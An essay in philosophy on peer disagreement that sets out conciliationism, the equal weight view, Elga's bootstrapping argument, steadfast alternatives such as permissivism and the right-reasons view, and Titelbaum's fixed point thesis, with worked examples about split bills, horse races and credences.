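# Peer disagreement, higher-order evidence and conciliationism

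## What makes a disagreement a peer disagreement?

Peer disagreement is disagreement between people who are about equally well placed to answer the question in dispute. For example, historians with access to the same records disagree about how much a wish to intimidate the Soviet Union influenced Harry Truman's decision to drop the atomic bomb on Japan. The main question for epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and reasonable belief, is what each party ought to believe after learning that the other disagrees.

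The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus counted unresolved disputes among the grounds for suspending judgement. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that if I have no more reason to suspect error in your mind than in my own, comparing our judgements leaves me in "a state of neutrality". Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, quotes both and argues that they are wrong. Kelly also separates how people should respond to disagreement from how they do respond. Groups tend to drift towards consensus, which may be sensible or timid depending on how much weight other people's judgements deserve.

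Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, starts from the fact that everyone has limited evidence and does not always respond to it in the best way. Someone with more information can help with the first problem. When two people have the same information but reach different conclusions, their disagreement suggests that somebody has reasoned badly, but the disagreement alone does not show who.

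### Credences, facts and tastes

The simplest way to describe someone's opinion of a claim is to say that they believe it, disbelieve it, or suspend judgement. This leaves out differences in confidence between beliefs. In *The Cognitive Science of Credence*, Jackson gives the example of believing both that the sun will rise tomorrow and that a visit to the gym will happen later today, while being much surer of the sunrise. Philosophers record this difference with credences, which are degrees of confidence in a claim, written as numbers from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Jackson's credence is about 0.8 for the gym visit and about 0.9999 for the sunrise.

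Bets are a traditional way to measure credences. If you would pay at most $0.80 for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise, your credence in rain is 0.8. The measure is rough, and Jackson repeats a well-known counterexample in which a Zen monk is confident about which mountain stands across the valley but has no preferences, and so no inclination to bet. Most people's credences are also less precise than a single number.

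Two people can share a belief and still disagree in their credences. Both may believe that the climate is warming, for example, one with a credence of 0.95 and the other with 0.6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) counts this as a disagreement but grants that the usage is slightly artificial.

Some differences of opinion seem not to raise the problem. If two people disagree about how many others are in the room, at least one of them is mistaken. If they disagree about whether sardines are tasty, most of us would say that neither has to be mistaken. Kölbel's *Faultless Disagreement* shows that this contrast is harder to defend than it looks. If sardines are tasty, the person who denies it believes something untrue, and if they are not, the other person does. So if believing something untrue is a mistake, one of them has made a mistake either way. Kölbel avoids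 this conclusion by adopting a form of relativism. Other philosophers say that the two people are only reporting their own preferences, and so do not really disagree.

Writers on peer disagreement mostly avoid this dispute by discussing only questions that have a factual answer, or that the parties can reasonably believe have one. Some philosophers treat lasting disagreement about ethics as a sign that there are no ethical facts, but Kelly sets that aside as a separate argument.

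Disputes about what to do can be treated the same way if they are restated as disputes about the claim "we should do this", but the restatement obscures a difference between judging and choosing. A doctor who cannot tell whether surgery or medication is better for a patient can suspend judgement, but she cannot avoid choosing, because the patient goes without surgery while she deliberates.

### Defining a peer

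An epistemic superior on some question is better placed than you to answer it, an epistemic inferior is worse placed, and an epistemic peer is equally well placed. A casual baseball fan who argues about the greatest player ever with someone who has written several histories of the game is arguing with a superior. If you disagree with your sister about the name of a town you both visited as children, and you know from long experience that her memory is about as good as yours, you are disagreeing with a peer. The ranking can change with the question. King (2012), in *Disagreement*, imagines a golfer's caddy whose IQ is ten points below the golfer's but who is better at judging which way a short putt will break.

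The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several factors that affect how well placed someone is to judge a question: cognitive ability, evidence, background knowledge, time spent on the question, distractions, bias, attentiveness and intellectual virtues. Philosophers disagree about how to define a peer in terms of such factors.

Writers on the subject usually credit the term "epistemic peer" to Gary Gutting, who used it in 1982 for people who are alike in intelligence, perspicacity, honesty, thoroughness and similar virtues. Kelly's definition also includes evidence: two people are peers on a question if they are equally familiar with the evidence and arguments that bear on it, and equal in general virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias.

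Peers can also be defined by their reliability alone, regardless of what produces it. Two people are likelihood peers on a claim if they are equally likely to judge it correctly. People who match on every factor in the encyclopedia's list will be likelihood peers, but people who do not match may be too, since their different strengths can balance out. In one of King's examples, Scott is better at logic and Tim at reading instruments, and they may be equally reliable overall.

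According to Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, you count a friend as a peer on a claim you are both about to judge if you think the two of you are equally likely to be mistaken should you disagree. Elga admits that this usage is not standard, but argues that it would be odd to call a friend your equal on a claim if you thought the friend was more likely to be wrong in a disagreement about it, however intelligent, honest and well informed you took them to be. The estimate also has to allow for circumstances. If you know that your friend cannot think straight in very hot weather and you can, a disagreement during a heatwave is not a disagreement between equals.

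Two cases in the encyclopedia show that someone can be your peer under one of these definitions but not the other. In one, you are confident that global warming is happening. You have not heard Taylor's opinion, but she knows and respects the expert consensus about as much as you do, so you think the two of you are equally likely to judge the matter correctly. You also think that if she turned out to deny global warming, there would be at least a 95% chance that you were right and she was wrong. Taylor is therefore your likelihood peer but not your peer in the conditional sense.

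In the other case, Janice and Danny have taken the same mathematics classes for years and have often got different answers to the same homework problem. When they disagreed, Janice was right 40% of the time, Danny was right 40% of the time, and both were wrong 20% of the time. The next time they disagree, if both have had the same amount of time and sleep, Danny should think Janice is as likely to be right as he is. She is his peer in both senses. Each of them is wrong in 60% of their disagreements, so two peers can be equally likely to be right without either having an even chance of it.

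The case of Taylor works only if "equally likely" means "about equally likely". When you disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of you is right, so any difference in your overall accuracy comes from your disagreements. If your overall chances of being right were exactly the same, each of you would have to be mistaken in half of those disagreements, and odds of 95 to 5 would be impossible. But a very small difference in accuracy makes those odds possible. Suppose you and Taylor answer 2,000 such questions. You agree on 1,980 of them, correctly every time, and disagree on 20, of which you get 19 right and she gets one. Your score is 1,999 and hers is 1,981, or 99.95% against 99.05%. Almost anyone would call the two of you equally reliable, even though you are right in 95% of your disagreements.

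The timing of the estimate also matters. Elga asks about a claim you have not yet judged, whereas in the encyclopedia you make the estimate after forming your own belief but before hearing the other person's. Someone who set aside all their conclusions about the climate might well give Taylor even odds. One of the main disputes between the rival views is whether you may use your own conclusion when rating the person who rejects it.

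### Why exact equality is rare

Even on looser definitions, the other person must be your equal and you must have reason to think so, because you can't respond to a disagreement with an equal you have never heard of. Evidence about other people can also mislead. You might reasonably take a wise adviser for a fool, so Elga frames the problem in terms of whom you count as a peer.

King argues that few real disagreements pass these tests when the issue is at all complicated. Even if evidence includes only arguments that people can state to one another, two philosophers would have to read the same books and articles, go to the same conferences, and perhaps even log their hours of thinking to make sure they matched before they shared all of it. Hardly anyone does this. If evidence also includes experiences and intuitions, sharing all of it is even harder, because describing an intuition to someone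 does not give them the intuition.

Equal skill in handling the evidence is not much easier to find. A reader who trusts the *National Enquirer* over the *New York Times* will probably end up with more false beliefs than a reader who does the opposite, even if both read both papers. Track records like Janice and Danny's would be the most direct way to compare two people's reliability, but they are often hard to get.

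Kelly answers this kind of worry by saying that equality always depends on how finely one measures. Two people can be "the same height" for ordinary purposes even if a precise enough instrument would separate them, and ordinary standards for intelligence or thoughtfulness are loose in the same way. King grants some of this but thinks that loose standards can count people as peers even when their evidence differs in a way that matters. Suppose two detectives share all the evidence in a murder case except the clue that proves the defendant guilty, which only one of them has. They are peers on a loose standard, yet the detective with the clue can plainly ignore the other's doubts. King's reply seems right for evidence, since a single item can decide a case. It is weaker against the likelihood and conditional definitions, which do not require the evidence to match.

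Biro and Lampert argue more radically, in *"Peer Disagreement" and Evidence of Evidence*, that strict peers could never disagree. They define strict peers as people with identical evidence, equal abilities, and equal use of those abilities on the claim in question. Suppose one such person believes the claim because of the evidence, and the other does not. If the other person does not accept that evidence, their evidence differs after all. If the other person accepts it but does not think that it supports the claim, the two are not reasoning equally well or in the same way. So every real dispute, on their account, is between near-peers. This result depends heavily on the requirement that both use their abilities equally well on this occasion. Without it, equals can easily disagree. Janice and Danny, for example, have identical records, but one of them may slip on any given problem.

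### When nobody knows who is better placed

Even if true peers are rare, the problem may not be, because people very often cannot rank themselves at all against the person who disagrees with them. Suppose your neighbour thinks property taxes will go up next year and you think they will not. You may have no idea how much she knows about local politics or how long she has thought about the question.

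The encyclopedia suggests only that it is plausible that such cases call for the same response as peer disagreement, and offers an analogy. Two people almost never weigh exactly the same, but if a decision depends on which of them is heavier and you cannot tell, you will decide just as you would if their weights were equal. Croce, in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, also finds it reasonable to treat the two situations alike, since you have no grounds in either for ranking yourself above or below the other person.

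*Epistemic Peerhood and the Epistemology of Disagreement* (Simpson, 2013) reaches a similar conclusion from a dispute about socialised healthcare. Two friends have each thought hard about the subject, and each can answer many of the other's criticisms. They surely differ somewhere in their evidence and talents, but that alone doesn't allow either to treat the other as an inferior, because the differences may favour the other side. King argues that peers are scarce but thinks that disagreement can still threaten a belief. King finds it plausible that you are not rational in holding a belief that someone else rejects if you have no reason to think you are better placed to be right, but leaves open how often people are in that position.

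The verdict on Danny and Janice is likely to last longer than the one on you and your neighbour. Learning one more fact about your neighbour, such as that she sits on the council's budget committee, could settle at once which of you is better placed, but one more homework problem would barely change what Danny thinks of Janice.

### Evidence about the evidence

Much of the debate depends on the distinction between first-order evidence, which bears directly on the disputed claim, and higher-order evidence, which bears on how good one's evidence is or how well one has reasoned from it. Whiting's *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence* illustrates the difference with a detective investigating whether the butler committed a murder. The clues at the scene are first-order evidence. The detective also knows that the butler is a friend and that friendship inclines people to think their friends innocent.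 This knowledge is higher-order evidence because it gives the detective a reason to question their own reading of the clues, without bearing on who committed the murder.

A single fact can be both first-order and higher-order evidence. If the detective's assistant reports that the clues point to the butler, the report is about the evidence, but it may also be an indirect sign that the butler did it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, every definition of the term is controversial. The entry gives disagreement as one source of such evidence. When an equally thoughtful and well-informed person draws a different conclusion from the same material, you arguably have reason to worry that you made an error.

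### The main answers

Philosophers who accept conciliationism hold that learning of a peer's disagreement generally requires you to move towards the peer's opinion. The best-known version is the equal weight view, on which a peer's opinion counts as much as your own, so that in a simple case credences of 0.8 and 0.4 would both become 0.6. On a steadfast view, it can be rational to keep your opinion. Kelly initially defended a steadfast view called the right-reasons view, on which whoever judged the original evidence correctly may keep their opinion and whoever misjudged it must change theirs. He later replaced it with the total evidence view, on which the right response depends on both the original evidence and the peers' opinions. On Jennifer Lackey's justificationist view, the better justified your belief was before the disagreement, the less you need to change it in response.

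## Why might a peer's opinion deserve as much weight as your own?

Defenders of the equal weight view usually start with the example of a restaurant bill. You and four friends can all see the total, and you agree to add a 20% tip and split the cost evenly. You and one of your friends each work out the shares in your heads. You become highly confident that each share is $43, while your friend becomes highly confident that it is $45.

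Christensen, who devised the case, adds conditions so that neither of you has an advantage. You have divided bills like this together for years. You nearly always agree, and when you have disagreed, she has been right as often as you. Neither of you is especially tired or has drunk more than the other, and neither felt more or less sure than usual about this sum. Christensen concludes that you should become less confident in $43 and more confident in $45, until you are about equally confident in each.

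According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the friends split the difference between their degrees of confidence in an answer, not between the answers themselves, so nobody should conclude that the shares are $44. The credence in each answer can also end up below 0.5, because both friends may be wrong. If their record were like Janice and Danny's, each answer would deserve a credence of only 0.4.

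Justin (2025) gives a similar case in *More Hope for Conciliationism*. You and a fellow copy-editor, Rory, count the mistakes in the same article. You find 76 and Rory finds 70. In the past, the two of you have agreed and been right 80% of the time, agreed and been wrong 10% of the time, and disagreed 10% of the time, with each of you right in half of the disagreements. Before you hear Rory's count, the chance that yours is right is 85%, which is the 80% plus the 5% of cases in which you disagree and you are right. (Justin says 80%, which leaves out that 5%.) Once you learn that Rory disagrees, the chance falls to 50%, your success rate in past disagreements. If Rory had agreed with you, it would have risen to about 89%.

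### Elga's definition

Equal weight for peers follows from a more general rule. According to Elga, when you find out that an adviser disagrees with you, your probability of being right should equal "your prior conditional probability that you would be right". If D is the fact that you disagree, and C is whatever you have learned about the circumstances of the disagreement, the rule is:

P_new(you are right) = P_prior(you are right, given D and C)

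Elga uses "prior" to mean the opinion you have when you set aside your reasoning about the disputed question and what you know of your friend's, which need not be an opinion you held earlier. Often you can find it by recalling what you thought before you started. If you settled the question years before you met this friend, you have to ask instead whom you would expect to be right if you left your reasoning out. Elga compares this to asking what you think of Jennifer Lopez apart from anything you have read in the tabloids. The principle of Independence requires you to set your reasoning aside in this way, and many critics of the view reject that principle.

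The probability is conditional on the circumstances of the disagreement, C. Suppose your friend can't think straight in a heatwave, and you would have said beforehand that this friend would be the mistaken one in 80% of hot-weather disagreements. When one arises, you should be 80% confident that your friend is mistaken. You may also take account of how much coffee each of you has drunk, or that a sum involves carrying a lot of ones and your friend often forgets to. But C can't include the steps of your own calculation. If it did, you would have to redo the disputed sum to work out the probability, and the rule would require only that you take account of everything you have learned, which hardly anyone would deny.

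The name "equal weight view" is a little misleading because the rule covers everyone, not only peers. Under it, you give more weight to an adviser you expected to be right in most of your disagreements, and less to one you expected to be wrong.

One variant of the restaurant case looks like a counterexample. Your friend, still your equal at arithmetic, says that each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill, and surely you need not take her answer seriously. Elga replies to a case of this kind that finding a friend's answer insane is itself one of the circumstances of the disagreement, and that before doing the sum, you would have expected to be right in most disputes where that happened. Christensen adds that you have checked your answer against the total, which is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and your friend very probably has not. But if she finds your answer just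 as crazy, and each of you has had to back down after about half of your past disputes of this sort, the odds that you are right are even again.

### Treating like cases alike

The encyclopedia compares peers to thermometers. If yours reads 72 and a friend's reads 75, and you know that they are equally reliable, it would be irrational to keep believing 72 just because that reading came from yours. It would be just as irrational to conclude from the mismatch alone that your friend's thermometer is broken. The analogy is imperfect because thermometers tend to be off by a little, so a figure between 72 and 75 may be a good estimate of the temperature, whereas $44 is a bad estimate of the bill.

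A more serious objection is that you can follow your own reasoning from the inside and feel its force, whereas you can only read a thermometer. Christensen replies with the case of two weather forecasters who have the same data, training and track record. Before they begin, each considers who would be more likely to have made a mistake if one put the chance of rain at 55% and the other at 45%, and each should answer that they would be equally likely. Each also knows in advance that their own reasoning will seem convincing if this happens, so feeling convinced when it does gives neither of them a reason to change that answer. This seems to me the hardest of Christensen's arguments to rebut, because it uses only judgements that the forecasters make from their own point of view.

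Christensen supports meeting a peer halfway with an example in which you and a colleague are doctors choosing between diagnoses A and B. Your credence is 0.65 in A and 0.35 in B, and hers is the reverse. If you know from long experience that she is slightly more reliable than you, you should treat the patient for B, even though only your own reasoning seems persuasive to you. That means moving more than halfway towards her view, so it would be odd to stop well short of halfway with a colleague who is just as reliable as you.

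Feldman, in *Reasonable Religious Disagreements*, uses a case about eyesight to argue that having an insight you cannot pass on to the other side does not justify holding on to a disputed belief. You and a friend, who see equally well and know each other to be honest, are looking out of a window at a college quad. You seem to see the dean standing in the middle of it, and your friend seems to see nobody. Neither of you can share your visual experience with the other. Still, once you have told each other what you see, you should both suspend judgement, because something has gone wrong with one of you and neither knows which.

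Feldman makes the same point about two detectives. One has evidence that Lefty committed a crime, the other has equally good evidence against Righty, and only one of the suspects can be guilty. When each detective learns that the other has such evidence, both should suspend judgement, even if neither has seen the other's file. Continuing to favour one's own suspect would be "a failure to treat like cases alike". Feldman thinks that theists and atheists who have discussed their disagreement thoroughly are in much the same position. This is harder to accept than the verdict about the dean, because two people at a window can easily establish that their eyesight is equally good, but there is no comparable test for religious insight. Feldman would reply that, without such a test, neither side has a reason to think its own insight is accurate and the other's is not.

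Ordinary testimony provides another argument. When you learn that a reliable person believes something, you gain a reason to believe it, and according to the encyclopedia's entry, this reason does not seem to depend on whether you already have an opinion. Its strength depends on how well placed the speaker is to judge, so a peer's opinion should count for as much as yours. Chaturvedi and Kashyap illustrate this in *Conciliation without Command* with a multiple-choice problem whose options are 23, 25, 28 and 29. You get 28 and a peer gets 25. You should become less confident in 28, but you should also think 25 is now more likely than 23 or 29, which neither of you chose.

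This is a good reason to give a peer's opinion some weight. Giving it equal weight also means treating your own opinion as one more report from a reliable source. An opponent will say that you have more than a report, because you also have the steps that led you to 28.

### The horse races

Elga argues that giving your own opinion even a little extra weight leads to absurdity. Suppose you and a friend you consider a peer are judging a race between horses A and B. You become confident that A won, and your friend becomes equally confident that B won. If you could now reasonably be 70% confident that you are right, you would have gained some evidence that you are the better judge, since you probably got this race right and your friend probably got it wrong.

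Now suppose that you and your friend judge a long series of races and compare verdicts, but never learn the results. In each dispute you may again be 70% confident that you are right, so after 100 disputes you should expect to have been right in about 70. If you treat the disputes as independent, you should be more than 99.99% confident that you were right in over half. You would be practically certain that you were the better judge, just from noticing how often your friend disagreed with you.

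Elga concludes that you were never entitled to the 70%. Any other figure above 50% leads to the same result if the series is long enough, and with a figure below 50% you could prove in the same way that you were the worse judge, so only 50% is left.

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning bootstrapping. Elga compares it to testing your colour vision by looking at a red wall, concluding that it is red because it looks red, and counting that as a success. This test would never reveal a mistake, however many walls you looked at.

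You could resist the argument by denying that the disputes are independent. Perhaps one of you is simply the better judge and is right every time you disagree, and there is a 70% chance that it is you. Then 100 disputes would make you no more confident that you are the better judge than one did. But you would still have gone from even odds to 70% without learning who was right in any of them. That increase is smaller than a rise to near-certainty, but no easier to justify.

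Defenders of the right-reasons view can say that only the person who judged the evidence correctly is entitled to extra confidence, so bad judges could not bootstrap. Elga replies that the reasoning is absurd even for a good judge, because comparing verdicts gives neither of you any evidence about who has done better. In a related example from Christensen, 17 diners, all brilliant at mental arithmetic, agree on $45. Staying fully confident in your own answer of $43 would be grossly irrational, even if $43 were correct. The example is convincing against the view that being right entitles you to ignore everyone else, but it doesn't show how far you should move when you are right and only one peer disagrees.

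David Enoch, whose reply Justin discusses, accepts the bootstrapping. He argues that you always have to reason from your own beliefs, so when a friend denies something you believe, you can justifiably count this as the friend's mistake. You should lose some confidence in yourself, but more in your friend. Enoch thinks that if we could never trust our abilities further than their track record supports, we would soon be sceptics about everything, which would be worse than bootstrapping.

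Justin answers that trusting your faculties while knowing that they sometimes fail is different from ignoring a sign that they have just failed. That seems right, so a defender of equal weight need not be a sceptic. You can trust your eyes at the races until someone with equally good eyes contradicts you. Justin also accuses Enoch of counting the disagreement twice, once as a reason to doubt yourself and once as a reason to doubt your friend. This is less persuasive. Christensen says that if two equally good watches show 4:10 and 4:20, you should trust both of them less than before. Doing so doesn't count the disagreement twice. The problem with Enoch's proposal is that it has you lose more trust in your friend than in yourself, and the only ground for this is that each of you has to start from your own beliefs.

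### Which part would a critic reject?

Justin breaks the conciliatory view into four claims. Peers are people equally well placed to have accurate beliefs about the question. Reasons for discounting a peer's opinion must be independent of the disputed reasoning. Both opinions deserve equal weight in an actual disagreement. Evidence about your reliability should change your confidence in the disputed claim itself.

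The last of these is easy to overlook. You might admit that Rory is as likely to be right as you are and still be sure that the article contains 76 mistakes. This would be strange, but some philosophers deny that doubts about your reasoning should always make you less confident in your conclusion. Justin does not try to refute them, since the question also arises for people who are tired or drugged and have nobody to disagree with. Justin therefore argues only that the conciliatory view probably follows if evidence about our own reliability should change our beliefs at all.

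Maria Lasonen-Aarnio objects that if you must give equal weight to whatever credence a peer turns out to have, you must already have regarded every possible credence as equally likely to be correct, and few of us start out so neutral. Justin replies that the requirement applies only when a peer actually disagrees, so you can be as confident as you like in a credence that nobody disputes. This reply doesn't cover peers who say something ridiculous. For those cases Justin, like Elga and Christensen, relies on a separate reason to discount the peer's opinion.

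### Do peers owe each other a change of mind?

All these arguments treat a peer's opinion as evidence. In 2013 the philosopher Fabienne Peter proposed that it is also something like a demand, drawing on a distinction Stephen Darwall makes in ethics. If someone is standing on your foot, you can point out that pain is bad, which is a reason anyone could give. You can also tell them to get off, and then part of their reason to move is your authority to demand it. Peter argues that peers who deliberate together are similarly accountable to one another, and that this is why each has to take the other's view into account.

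Chaturvedi and Kashyap think that evidence alone explains why a peer's opinion deserves weight, without any appeal to a demand the peer makes on you. They imagine two equally good logicians, Gargi and Maitreyi, who disagree about whether a conclusion follows from some premises. Gargi's credence is 0.9 and Maitreyi's is 0.1, and Gargi should move to 0.5. In a second version there is no Maitreyi, but Gargi learns that she has swallowed a drug that makes her right only half the time on such problems. She should again move to 0.5, even though nobody is making a demand on her.

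Chaturvedi and Kashyap's case of the absent peer is stronger than the comparison, which is not decisive by itself because two different reasons could support the same change. In their case, you discover that someone as reliable as you worked on your problem, reached the opposite answer and died without ever hearing of you. You have as much reason to reconsider as if they were in the room, but they can't hold you accountable. Chaturvedi and Kashyap also point out that in 2019 Peter herself compared a peer's disagreement to reading about implicit bias after ranking job applicants. Both are signs that you may have trusted yourself too much.

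They do allow that people engaged in a shared inquiry, such as co-authors or scientists in the same field, may have duties to one another. Drawing on work by Will Fleisher, they suggest that these people may owe one another answers to objections as well as a proper response to the evidence. A co-author who read your objection, lowered her confidence by the right amount and never wrote back would have done what the equal weight view requires, but you could still complain that she owed you a reply.

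## Can it be reasonable to hold your ground?

The arguments for equal weight rely on a symmetry. You and your friend can both see the bill and are equally good at arithmetic, so she seems to have the same reasons for preferring her answer as you have for preferring yours. Philosophers who think you may keep your opinion either look for something that breaks the symmetry or deny that the disagreement is a sign of error. Their claim is about what it is rational to believe. Stubbornness might also be useful, for instance by keeping a neglected scientific theory alive, but that would not make the theory more likely to be true.

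### Private evidence

Peter van Inwagen believes that we could not have free will if the past and the laws of nature settled everything we do. David Lewis, a philosopher whose ability van Inwagen greatly admired, rejected this view and knew all the arguments for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, van Inwagen's defence of holding firm in such cases is that you may have an insight you cannot communicate. If so, your peer reached a different conclusion from different evidence, and might have agreed with you if she had yours. Her disagreement then gives you no reason to think you misjudged anything. (On definitions that require peers to have the same evidence, the two of you were never peers, but the argument still matters on looser ones.)

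Neither you nor a colleague can pass your intuitions on to the other. In Feldman's case of the dean on the quad, both friends at the window have visual experiences that they cannot share, and both should still suspend judgement. To hold firm, you would need some reason to think that your private evidence is better than your friend's, such as having waved to the dean a minute earlier and seen him wave back.

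Michael Huemer has proposed that an experience is stronger evidence for you simply because it is yours. On this view, the friends' evidence differs even after they have told each other everything. But the view gives each friend more reason to trust their own experience, so it seems to let both keep their original beliefs about the dean, which is hard to accept.

### Trusting yourself

Other philosophers think the difference lies in the standpoint from which you have to reason. Richard Foley holds that you are "entitled to make what [you] can of the conflict" using the faculties and opinions you have confidence in, even if the other person is challenging them. Ralph Wedgwood thinks it rational to have a basic trust in your own faculties that you cannot extend to anyone else's. Two peers may look interchangeable to an onlooker, but each has to reason from their own point of view. David Enoch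 argues on a similar basis that you should lose more confidence in your friend than in yourself.

Alvin Plantinga adds that a disputed claim often still seems true after you learn that a peer rejects it. Any response might be wrong, he argues, so you can do no better than believe what seems true to you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make one of two equal lines look longer. That line still looks longer after you measure both and find them equal, but you shouldn't believe that it is, because it also seems to you that your ruler works. In the same way, it seems to you that your friend is as good at arithmetic as you are and that she got $45, so your own standpoint gives you a reason to change your mind.

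Self-trust also appears to justify too much. Suppose a first-year medical student sees a fracture on a child's X-ray, and a radiologist says that the line is a normal part of a growing bone. The student has to rely on their own reasoning, just as a peer would, yet almost everyone thinks the student should move a long way towards the radiologist's view, if not defer completely. A defender can reply that self-trust adds only some weight to your own side, which an expert's greater skill outweighs. That reply explains why the student should yield, but Elga's horse-race argument counts against giving your own side any extra weight.

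### When more than one opinion is reasonable

Another defence of steadfastness starts from permissivism, the view that two people can respond differently to the same evidence without either making a mistake. Permissivists reject uniqueness, the thesis that for any body of evidence and any claim, there is exactly one rational attitude.

In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly describes a case in which you have a credence of 0.7 in some hypothesis and a colleague with the same evidence has a credence slightly below 0.7. Both credences are reasonable, and before you met, each of you accepted that someone with the other's credence would be reasonable. On the equal weight view, you must now lower your credence a little and your colleague must raise theirs. Kelly sees no reason for either of you to change your credence, since neither has learned of anything that looks like a mistake.

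A defender of equal weight could say that the case is impossible, but that means accepting uniqueness, which Kelly thinks is a serious drawback. Uniqueness is most plausible if the only options are belief, disbelief and suspended judgement, but the equal weight view needs finer distinctions. An atheist and an agnostic can meet halfway only if they use numbers, for example by moving from credences of 0.1 and 0.5 in God's existence to 0.3. Applied to exact credences, uniqueness implies that 0.7 may be perfectly rational and 0.69 a mistake. It also implies that there is only one rational set of starting probabilities, the ones a person would have before getting any evidence. Many Bayesians, who model learning as updating such probabilities, allow any starting point that obeys the laws of probability, and even stricter Bayesians typically deny that there is a single correct one.

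Kelly thinks the strongest case for uniqueness is one that Roger White made in 2005, though White did not quite endorse the thesis. In one of White's arguments, a juror knows that the evidence makes it reasonable to believe that the defendant is guilty and equally reasonable to believe that he is innocent. The juror could form one of these beliefs by studying the evidence, or take a pill that produces one at random. If both beliefs really are reasonable, studying the evidence seems no more likely to lead the juror to the truth than taking the pill. White suggests that since this is absurd, the evidence cannot make both beliefs reasonable.

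Permissivists can reply that jurors apply standards, such as how readily to accept a coincidence, rather than picking a belief at random. Each juror may think their own standards are a good guide to the truth. But a juror who admits that other people's standards are just as reasonable still has to explain why their own are more likely to lead to the right verdict. White's argument is also much weaker against Kelly's case, because a pill that chose between 0.7 and 0.69 would do little harm.

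Several conciliationists deny that their view depends on uniqueness. One good reason is that the equal weight view can rest on how likely you are to be right, whether or not anyone has been irrational. Suppose Gideon Rosen is correct that a jury can split over a hard case without any juror being unreasonable. A juror who learns that equally reliable colleagues are evenly split still has little reason to be confident in a guilty verdict. Permissivism also can't justify holding your ground when the disagreement is too large. If reasonable credences on the evidence can differ by at most 0.2, and you are at 0.7 while your colleague is at 0.2, at least one of you has made a mistake, and it may be you. Permissivism best supports holding your ground when the difference is small and each of you knows that the other is being reasonable.

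### Right reasons

Private evidence, self-trust and permissivism would each allow both parties to stay where they are. The right-reasons view allows this only to the one who judged the original evidence correctly. Kelly first argued for it in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument by listing what you have to go on at two times. Before you hear from your peer, you have the original evidence, E, and you conclude from it that some claim is true. Afterwards you have three things:

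- E itself
- the fact that you, a competent judge, accept the claim on the basis of E
- the fact that your peer, an equally competent judge, rejects the claim on the basis of E

The two opinions are opposed and equally strong, so they cancel out. That leaves the original evidence, E, which supports the claim as strongly as it did before. If you read E correctly, you should keep your view, and if your peer misread it, she should change hers, as she should have done before you met. On this argument, it can be reasonable to hold your ground even when both opinions get equal weight.

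*Conciliatory Views of Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (Matheson 2009) defends conciliation against Kelly, and the encyclopedia credits Matheson with this objection to the list. Before the conversation, you knew that you were a competent judge and what you had concluded, so your own opinion was already part of your evidence. When your peer's opinion cancels it, you lose support you used to have.

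Suppose E alone makes the claim three times as likely to be true as false, and a competent judge's opinion multiplies or divides those odds by four. If you count your own opinion from the start, your odds before the conversation are 12 to 1, a credence of about 0.92. Your peer's opposing opinion lowers them to 3 to 1, or 0.75. Kelly's argument omits your opinion from the first count but includes it in the second, so the odds appear to stay at 3 to 1.

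Kelly had reasons for not counting your own belief as evidence. People do not normally cite their own belief as evidence for what they believe, and since your belief rests on E, counting both may count E twice. But when a forensic expert concludes that the evidence in a case points to the defendant, that conclusion strengthens the case, even though the expert examined nothing new. If that is right, your own verdict should also count for something when you know you are good at judging such evidence. And if it should count for nothing, it cannot cancel your peer's. Kelly could fall back on his claim in the same paper that a peer's opinion is evidence about what E supports but not about the disputed claim itself. But then it would be hard to explain why 17 brilliant diners who agree on $45 should shake your confidence in $43.

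Matheson's objection shows that the disagreement should lower your confidence somewhat, but in the example it only falls to 0.75, well short of an even split. Kelly, too, later gave up the argument and adopted the total evidence view. If two equally good judges disagree about whether E supports the claim, you should suspend judgement about whether it does. Some conciliationists, including Feldman, go further than the objection and argue that you should then suspend judgement about the claim as well. This step assumes that what you think about your evidence limits what you may believe based on it.

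### Titelbaum's fixed point

Someone who violates that limit outright shows epistemic akrasia, which means believing something while also believing that your evidence does not support it. "Akrasia" is Greek for weakness of will, as when a smoker lights a cigarette while thinking it would be a mistake. An akratic diner would think, "My share is $43, but I have no good reason to believe that." Most philosophers consider this irrational, although Christensen argues in *Epistemic Akrasia* that it sometimes is not.

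Titelbaum's *Rationality's Fixed Point* defends the right-reasons view by appeal to the irrationality of akrasia. Its only premise is that you can never rationally hold an attitude while believing that it is irrational for you to hold it in your present situation. From this Titelbaum derives the fixed point thesis: "Mistakes about the requirements of rationality are mistakes of rationality." The thesis is surprising because we can usually be wrong without being irrational, as when we trust a good forecast of rain and it stays dry. It covers only truths that you could in principle work out by thinking, so misreading a rule of logic written on a colleague's napkin does not count.

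For the first part of the derivation, suppose that rationality requires you to hold a certain belief, and that you could also rationally think this belief irrational. Then you could be fully rational while thinking the belief irrational. But if you lack the required belief, you are not fully rational. If you hold it, you are akratic, so again you are not fully rational. This combination is therefore impossible, and you could not rationally think the required belief irrational.

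This covers only one kind of mistake about your present situation. To extend the result, Titelbaum considers the rule that you should believe what reliable sources tell you. Suppose a reliable source tells you that it is irrational to believe anything on someone else's word. If you follow the rule, you will believe this on the source's word while thinking it irrational to do so, which makes you akratic.

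The rule therefore needs an exception, but an exception only for statements that contradict the rule itself is too narrow. You can see your hands, and the source might tell you that either it is irrational to believe anything on someone's word or you have no hands. That statement doesn't contradict the rule, so you accept it. Since you have hands, you then infer that it is irrational to believe anything on someone's word, which makes you akratic again. Titelbaum concludes that you should never accept anything that contradicts a truth about what rationality requires, in your situation or any other.

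Titelbaum then applies the thesis to Greg and Ben, who are equally good at arithmetic. Greg reaches the answer their evidence entails, and Ben reaches a different one. Titelbaum first supposes that a thousand expert mathematicians tell Greg that the evidence entails Ben's answer. If Greg defers to them, he will believe that he ought to have accepted Ben's answer from the start. That belief about what rationality required is false, so it is irrational under the thesis. Titelbaum reasons that if a thousand experts cannot rationally convert Greg, a hundred cannot rationally bring him to suspend judgement, and Ben alone cannot rationally change his view at all.

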